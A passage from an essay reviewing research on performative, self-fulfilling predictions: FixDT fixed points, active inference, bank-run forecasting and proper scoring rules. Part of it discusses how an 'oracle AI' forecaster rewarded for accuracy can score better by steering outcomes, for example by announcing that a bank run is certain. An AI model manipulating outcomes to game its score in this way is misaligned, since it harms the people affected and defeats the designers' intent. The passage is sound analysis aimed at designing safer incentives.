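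Demski explains part of the problem by distinguishing attracting from repelling fixed points. Applying the response function repeatedly moves nearby beliefs towards an attracting fixed point and away from a repelling one. Here 0.2 and 0.8 are attracting and 0.5 is repelling. Starting from 0.51, the response function gives 0.53, 0.59, 0.77 and 0.8. Starting from 0.49, it gives 0.47, 0.41, 0.23 and 0.2.

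Some hypotheses always predict the same fixed point. If the robot predicts 0.75, the motor runs 80% of the time, so a hypothesis that predicts 0.8 does better than the robot's own prediction and gains weight. If the robot predicts 0.51, the motor runs 53% of the time, so a hypothesis that predicts 0.5 does worse and loses weight, even though 0.5 is also a fixed point. Demski concludes, from a sketch rather than a proof, that an agent can probably learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. He adds that this may be a serious loss, because the attracting fixed points can be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. An agent may fail to find even a good attracting point if it starts with too much weight on the wrong hypothesis, as the robot stuck at 0.2 shows.

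### Replies from readers

One reader saw little wrong with confining the agent to attracting fixed points, and posted a sketch beneath *FixDT* of a model in which the agent learns them. The agent watches two devices, each with two possible positions. It knows that it controls one device and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but not which is which, so it gives each possibility a weight of one half. If the agent predicts a position with probability x, the device it controls takes that position with probability ½ + ½∛(2x − 1). This function exaggerates any prediction above or below one half, and its attracting fixed points are 0 and 1.

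At first, the agent can assign a probability of about 0.68 to its preferred position for each device. The device it controls then takes that position about 85% of the time, and the other device does so 50% of the time. The agent can use this difference to learn which device it controls. As the evidence builds up, its prediction for that device approaches certainty and its prediction for the other falls to one half. If the controlled device instead responds to a prediction x with probability ½ + ½(2x − 1)³, which shrinks predictions towards one half, the agent's only fixed point is 0.5 for both devices. Both devices then take each position half the time, so the agent can't learn which one it controls.

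Another reader argued that failing to learn repelling fixed points is no worse than an ordinary gap in experience. For example, you would also never find out if doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes created utopia. The reader also thought an agent could look for repelling points deliberately. If beliefs are pushed outwards all around a region, there must be a fixed point inside it.

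Demski accepted the comparison with the handstand, but replied that exploration cannot confirm a fixed point the agent doesn't already believe in, unless the agent holds beliefs it considers inaccurate. He also thought that a hypothesis that correctly located a repelling point would not reliably profit from this and would eventually lose its influence through bad luck. The reader answered that if the agent does adopt the point, any hypothesis that implies it isn't a fixed point will make wrong predictions and lose weight, but the two did not reach agreement.

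The motor example gives each of them some support. With a weight of 0.7 on the true hypothesis, the average has another fixed point at about 0.54. If the robot adopts it, the motor runs 61% of the time. The true hypothesis predicts this, while the false one predicts 37%, so a robot that kept choosing the middle fixed point would learn the truth and settle at 0.5. That favours the reader, but only if the robot's hypotheses include the complete response function. With a weight of 0.4, the middle and good fixed points both disappear, and the robot cannot explore without breaking the epistemic constraint.

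### Motors that help

Whether a fixed point attracts depends on how the motor responds, so motors could be designed to make the useful fixed points easy to learn. Demski calls such motors "friendly actuators". The simplest motor runs with exactly the probability that the robot predicts. It is not especially friendly, because every prediction is then a fixed point and none of them attracts.

He borrows a possible design from active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain produces movements by predicting them and that these predictions lean towards success. The motor could shift the robot's prediction towards the better outcome. If running is better, for instance, the motor might run with a probability halfway between the robot's prediction and 1. A prediction of 0.6 would give a probability of 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 would give 0.9, and so on towards 1, the only fixed point. The robot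 could no longer keep the motor off, but it would not want to when running is better.

Demski objects that the motor must now encode which outcome is better. The more it shifts the prediction, the easier the robot's task becomes, so the designer might as well have the motor make the best decision. That would bring back the ordinary picture, in which an agent forms beliefs and then acts on them. This is a good objection to using such motors as a general theory of choice, but a weaker one to using them in a machine whose designer already knows what each motor is for.

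*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* finds a different fault in active inference, which represents a goal as a belief held at an artificially high probability. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She thinks she is 25% likely to train, so her chance of winning is 12%. If she sets her belief in winning at 28%, she can make her beliefs consistent by raising her probability of training to 75%. But she ought to train for certain. If she sets her belief in winning above 36%, even a 100% probability of training won't make her beliefs consistent, so she has to distort some other belief.

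The post instead proposes a slight upward pull on her belief that she will win. Evidence constrains her estimates of what training achieves but not her belief that she will train, since any value of that belief makes itself true. The pull therefore moves that belief, possibly all the way to 1, and barely affects the others. It also avoids FixDT's search through every fixed point, which the post describes as too demanding. However, an agent that moves by small steps may stop at a mediocre fixed point, a problem the post leaves open.

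### Agents that learn to predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a group working mainly at Google, contains the most developed mathematics of self-predicting agents so far. It draws on Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency. The agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent's own future actions. The agent updates these hypotheses after each observation and each action it takes, so its actions can be evidence about the world, and in particular about other agents that resemble it.

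When the main version of these agents acts, it ignores its predictions of its own behaviour and takes the action with the highest expected reward, given that it takes that action. Its self-predictions become accurate afterwards, as it learns from what it does, provided that its hypotheses include the true universe. A more limited version uses its self-predictions to estimate what it will do later, but still picks its current action by comparing rewards. FixDT requires an agent to choose among self-consistent predictions, and neither version does this. Both therefore keep action separate from prediction, and Meulemans and colleagues describe the theory as a form of evidential decision theory.

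They do supply part of the account of learning that Demski found missing. In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Both defect at first, but each round of matching moves makes the copy hypothesis more probable. If a quarter of the prior weight is on strategies that would always defect in such a match, the agents eventually cooperate for good if they start with more than a 20% probability of facing a copy, and defect forever if they start with less. Their predictions become accurate in both cases, so the prior determines which self-consistent outcome they reach, even though both agents prefer cooperation.

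A more general result is less encouraging. For any environment and any set of deterministic strategies, the agents following those strategies can hold beliefs that make the strategies look best to them and that experience never contradicts. An agent might never depart from its routine, for example, because it believes that doing so would be a disaster. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "self-fulfilling trap", and the robot stuck at 0.2 is in much the same position. They suggest more active exploration, but warn that random experiments can do an agent permanent harm.

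### Plans that feel like predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea that predicting an action is the same as planning it. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025) describes how he gets out of bed by picturing himself getting up a few moments later and letting the picture cause the movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he regards it as a plan because its role in his mind is to control his actions. He can therefore change it without first persuading himself that he will probably get up, and without letting the benefits of a belief influence what he thinks is true.

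A FixDT robot cannot make this distinction, because a single number is both its forecast and its motor command. Yudkowsky's forecast can take account of all the mornings he stayed in bed, while he still plans to get up. Once he has made the plan, he has good reason to expect to carry it out, but that expectation results from his choice and is not how he makes it.

His evidence about people comes from introspection, and he doubts that many readers will recognise what he describes. He accepts that some people get results by talking themselves into a belief, and he thinks this works by overwriting the plan. He argues against active inference as a general theory of agency by pointing to the chess computer Deep Blue, which kept prediction and planning entirely separate and played very well. This shows that an agent need not work as FixDT describes, but Demski's proposal requires only that an agent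 could work that way.

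## A broadcaster that forecasts bank runs

*FixDT* also describes a forecaster that, unlike the post's robot with its motor, can affect events only through its audience. Popular News Network, or PNN, is an imaginary broadcaster that reports expert forecasts of which banks are about to collapse. As in Merton's parable, depositors who hear that a bank is in trouble withdraw their money, so PNN's forecasts can start runs or prevent them. PNN applies FixDT's two constraints by reporting as accurately as it can and, when several forecasts would each be accurate, picking the one with the fewest runs.

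Runs become more common anyway. PNN's analysts find that the weekly number of runs roughly follows the forecast but is about 5% higher on average. If PNN forecasts 100 runs, there are about 105. Honest reporters conclude that their forecast was too low and forecast 105 the next week, which produces about 110. At that rate, the weekly number doubles in about fourteen weeks. On these figures, a forecast of zero runs would be accurate and the best available. But zero is a repelling fixed point, so a forecast even slightly above it would start the increase again.

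PNN's executives borrow a remedy from active inference, in which predictions lean towards success. They tell reporters to take 10% off their honest forecasts. Reporters who would have forecast 105 runs now publish 94.5, and about 99 follow. The next week they publish about 89. The number of runs now shrinks by 5.5% a week instead of growing by 5%.

Demski objects that the published numbers are no longer really probabilities, and that if PNN doesn't want calibrated numbers, it has little reason to use probability theory at all. His second objection is that viewers can notice the bias and correct for it. If they read 94.5 as 105, about 110 runs follow and the upward drift resumes. Demski accepts that shading the forecast will sometimes work, depending on whether the audience reacts to the published number or to what it thinks PNN believes.

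Mennen's reply to the patient who wanted to be certain of recovery doesn't work against PNN, because PNN can publish 94.5 while privately and accurately expecting 99. The case against shading has to rest on honesty and keeping the audience's trust. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on forecasts that affect their outcomes, likewise notes that using a forecast's influence for good ends may undermine its credibility, while trying only to reduce that influence may give up real benefits.

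### Paying for accuracy

PNN's reporters are honest because their employer tells them to be. Another broadcaster might instead pay its forecaster for accuracy, or train a computer model to be accurate. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts under which honesty gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Under squared-error loss, for example, a forecast of p costs (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event's actual chance is q, the expected loss is

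(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is one half. A forecaster who cannot influence q can only reduce the inaccuracy, which she does by setting p equal to q. If her forecast changes q, she can also lower her loss by making the event more predictable.

Suppose that when the broadcaster forecasts a run on a certain bank with probability p, the chance of a run is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the same function that gave the patient a reason to be certain of recovery. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.25. A forecast of 1 makes the chance of a run 0.9, and its expected loss is only 0.10, of which 0.01 comes from inaccuracy and 0.09 from unpredictability. A forecast of 0 also has an expected loss of 0.10. For any p the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which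 is highest at 0.5, the only honest forecast.

The forecaster is paid the same for forecasting 0 or 1, although the difference matters a great deal to the depositors. A small change in the function can make the forecaster prefer to forecast 1. If f(p) = 0.12 + 0.8p, the penalty is 0.12 for forecasting 0 and 0.08 for forecasting 1, so the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, and a run then happens 92% of the time.

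### How far the best score is from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem is general. ("Performative" predictions influence what they predict.) They were partly interested in "oracle AI", a proposed kind of AI that would make forecasts without pursuing goals of its own. In their model, an expert, human or machine, knows the response function and chooses the forecast with the best expected score.

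They show that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence) and any fixed point that gives every outcome some probability, there is a response function that has that point as its only fixed point but under which some other forecast scores better. This happens even when the response function dampens the forecast's influence, so that a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome. They also show that if the scoring rule is smooth and a smooth response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both accurate and best-scoring.

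This is because a small exaggeration adds less inaccuracy than it removes unpredictability. Suppose f(p) = 0.14 + 0.8p, so that 0.7 is accurate. A forecast of 0.71 makes the real chance 0.708. The rule squares the gap of 0.002, so the penalty for inaccuracy is only 0.000004, while the unpredictability falls from 0.21 to about 0.207. The forecaster therefore improves her score by exaggerating a little, and in this example she does best by forecasting 1.

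Oesterheld and colleagues also use a bank run as an example. Their response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under Mennen's rule, a forecaster who wants the bank to survive should forecast 0.1. A forecaster who minimises squared error should forecast 1. The chance of a run is then 94.6% and her expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either 0.1 or 0.9.

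The paper limits the size of this problem using L, the maximum slope of the response function, which measures the forecaster's influence. With two outcomes and squared-error scoring, the best-scoring forecast differs from the actual chance by at most L/2. If L is below 1, there is only one accurate forecast, and the best-scoring one lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of it. For example, when f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is 0.875, but the forecaster scores best by forecasting 1, which makes the actual chance 0.9. That forecast is 0.1 from the actual chance and 0.125 from the accurate forecast, the largest gaps the two limits allow. When L is 0.8, the second limit is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

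For events with only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on L can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as she likes, but the stakes must then vary enormously. A human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for precision near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents for precision near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate requires such uneven stakes. With three or more outcomes no such rule exists, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to L when L is small. In simulations of 948 random response functions with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

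When several forecasts would be accurate, these special two-outcome rules favour either the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as a possible danger because it gives the forecaster an incentive other than honesty. Swapping the roles of the two outcomes in the rule reverses which end it favours, so a designer who knows that runs are bad could reward the lowest accurate forecast. In theory, this would approximately implement Mennen's rule.

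### Forecasters that ignore their influence

These failures all involve a forecaster who takes her own influence into account. She could instead treat the current chance as given, forecast that, observe how the chance has changed, and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with a strictly proper rule, the forecasts at which this process stops are exactly the fixed points. When f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the process follows the same path as the patient's regress and ends at 0.5. They also give conditions under which several familiar methods reach fixed points or come close. These include gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps and is usually used to train AI systems, and prediction markets in which no single trader has much weight.

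In this process, the fixed point depends on where the forecaster starts, and nobody chooses it. With the bank-run function above, a forecaster who starts at 0.55 drifts down to 0.1, and one who starts at 0.65 drifts up to 0.9. Both end up honest, but one bank is fairly safe and the other will probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI of this kind could be safer, because it doesn't select among fixed points in pursuit of any goal. Mennen would have the forecaster select the fixed point it prefers. That rule is attractive when the forecaster's preferences are good, but the caution of Oesterheld and colleagues is more attractive when nobody can be sure of them.

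Demski had written about this in October 2019, in a commentary on his story about Predict-O-Matic, a machine that predicts whatever people ask it to. Citing Mennen's post, he noted that logical induction represents its fixed points explicitly, so it can select the best one by some criterion, though it does this by exhaustive search, which takes a great deal of computation. Ordinary learning algorithms don't represent and compare fixed points this way, and Demski thought they typically fail to guarantee a fixed point at all. They might cycle or wander forever. He compared this to fashion, where publicity can fix a trend in place, as it did for a long time with neckties in business, or end it by making it too common.

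When f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who always adopts the latest result alternates between two values, for example 0.8 and 0.2. If she moves only halfway towards the latest result each time, she reaches 0.5 in one step and stays there. The learning method therefore matters as much as the response function, and Demski said he was very uncertain how a real system would behave. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a practical version of the problem. A company can retrain its model on data the old model helped create, but the new model changes the data again, so the company is always using an out-of-date model.

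*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) is more encouraging about accuracy. It proves that a forecaster who does not know the response function can still learn to make calibrated forecasts from repeated experience. This holds even if the function jumps, because the forecaster can randomise, much as Mennen's agent relies on a small random error. The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data roughly halves it. This answers Palacio-Vera's complaint that the forecaster in the 1954 papers had to know everyone's reactions in advance, but only for events that recur often enough to learn from.

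But Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can have the highest expected loss of any forecast, as 0.5 does when f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. He concludes that calibration alone is too weak a goal, since a forecaster can often reduce expected loss by making events more predictable. For a bank, that could mean making failure certain. Mennen's rule avoids this by putting accuracy first, but it doesn't help when the only accurate forecast is a poor one.

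### Changing the question or the score

When a forecast affects the outcome, a forecaster can sometimes stay accurate by predicting what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. If a forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, so that cases rise, neither forecast is accurate. The forecaster can instead predict many cases without distancing and few with it, which is accurate whatever the government does.

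This works only if the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome, so it suits PNN poorly. A forecast of what will happen if depositors withdraw their money is easy to get right but useless, because the withdrawals are the run. PNN could instead forecast what will happen if the central bank guarantees all deposits, but depositors would still hear that forecast and could react to it.

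Even when the condition covers every route, ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail, because the forecaster can influence which condition comes about. An epidemic forecaster might exaggerate the benefits of distancing if distancing makes cases easier to predict. For decisions of this kind, one solution from Boeken and colleagues is to give the forecaster a stake in how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a suitably scaled reward for accuracy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, so that a forecaster who steers the decision towards a predictable outcome gains no advantage over rivals who can predict it equally well.

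Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to change the score so that it estimates only the gap between the forecast and the actual probabilities. The forecaster then gains nothing by making events predictable. With squared error, this means keeping (p − q)² and dropping q(1 − q). Nobody can observe q directly, but two independent outcomes under the same forecast are enough to estimate (p − q)². If each outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the product (p − first outcome) × (p − second outcome) equals (p − q)² on average. PNN could try this with two similar banks that received the same forecast, provided that a run on one didn't spread to the other.

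Under this score, every accurate forecast has an expected loss of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer extreme fixed points. PNN can then choose among all the fixed points by counting bank runs. Of the schemes described here, this is the closest to Mennen's division of labour between accuracy and utility.

### Leap and Imps

Philosophers had already encountered the conflict between being accurate and scoring well. Epistemic decision theory is about choosing credences, or degrees of belief, much as ordinary decision theory is about choosing actions, but with accuracy as the only goal. In 2013 Hilary Greaves tested it on cases in which credences affect the facts and found that no version matched intuition in all of them.

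In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore a fixed point. But for a credence of x, his expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is zero only at 0 and 1. If Bob cares only about minimizing this error, he should be certain that he will either make it or fall, and he has no reason to prefer one to the other. Mennen's rule allows every credence, so Bob can choose 1 because he wants to survive.

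Imps is a harder case because maximising accuracy would lead Emily to believe something obviously false. She can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, so her total expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out. She can predict this perfectly, so her total error is only 1, for the child she can see.

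Mennen's rule excludes the bribe. The first child is there whatever Emily believes, so any fixed point must give that proposition a probability of 1, which makes 0.5 the only accurate credence for each of the other propositions. "Accuracy first" therefore has to mean choosing among fixed points. If it meant minimising total expected error, Emily would have to deny what she sees, and the bank's forecaster would have to announce that a run is certain.

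Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend a similar verdict by distinguishing having a credence from the act of adopting it. They hold that an act is good if it changes the world for the better, whereas a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. Adopting the false belief would make Emily more accurate overall, but once she held it, she would have to judge another set of credences more accurate than her own, which makes her epistemically irrational. They compare the bribe to buying your partner socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. The gift then matches her wishes, but not in the right way. On their account, every credence in Leap is rational, because Bob will estimate whichever one he holds to be the most accurate.

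Their account therefore supports the accuracy half of Mennen's rule, but gives less support to ranking accuracy above utility. Konek and Levinstein treat the choice of which credence to adopt as practical, and accept that practical and epistemic rationality can conflict. Someone with enough at stake might then have good practical reasons to take the bribe. Mennen's argument that utility should never outweigh accuracy depends on the agent having a single set of probabilities that she can't knowingly set wrong.

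Konek and Levinstein also differ from Mennen when the response function jumps. In one of their cases, Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence in it is below one half, and certainly won't otherwise. They accept that every credence she could have is irrational, and blame this on the cruelty of the world. Mennen's small random error would instead leave her with a credence very close to one half.

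In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen argues against Konek and Levinstein that if the norms of rational belief are good because they help people become accurate, they should take account of how adopting a belief affects its accuracy. Similarly, a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one of equal market value should consider that the new car will lose value as soon as she buys it, even though that is a fact about the purchase and not about what makes a car valuable.

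Marxen's own example is a student called Sony who must do some unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. He will do badly if he skips it, and he skips such work whenever he is highly confident that things will go badly. Judging by his history, he has an even chance of avoiding this pessimism. A credence of 0.5 that he will do badly therefore seems reasonable, but its expected squared error is 0.25. If he were certain of doing badly, he almost surely would, and his expected error would be close to zero. So if he ought to maximise accuracy, he ought not to hold the belief that seems reasonable.

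Mennen's rule gives different recommendations depending on whether Sony's present credence settles if he prepares. If it does, 0.5 isn't accurate, because a student with that credence is not pessimistic enough to skip the work and will do well. The accurate credences are then near 0 and near 1, and he should choose the one near 0. If he may still become pessimistic later, 0.5 is accurate, and so is a credence near 1, which would make him pessimistic at once. He should then choose 0.5, since it leaves him an even chance of doing well.
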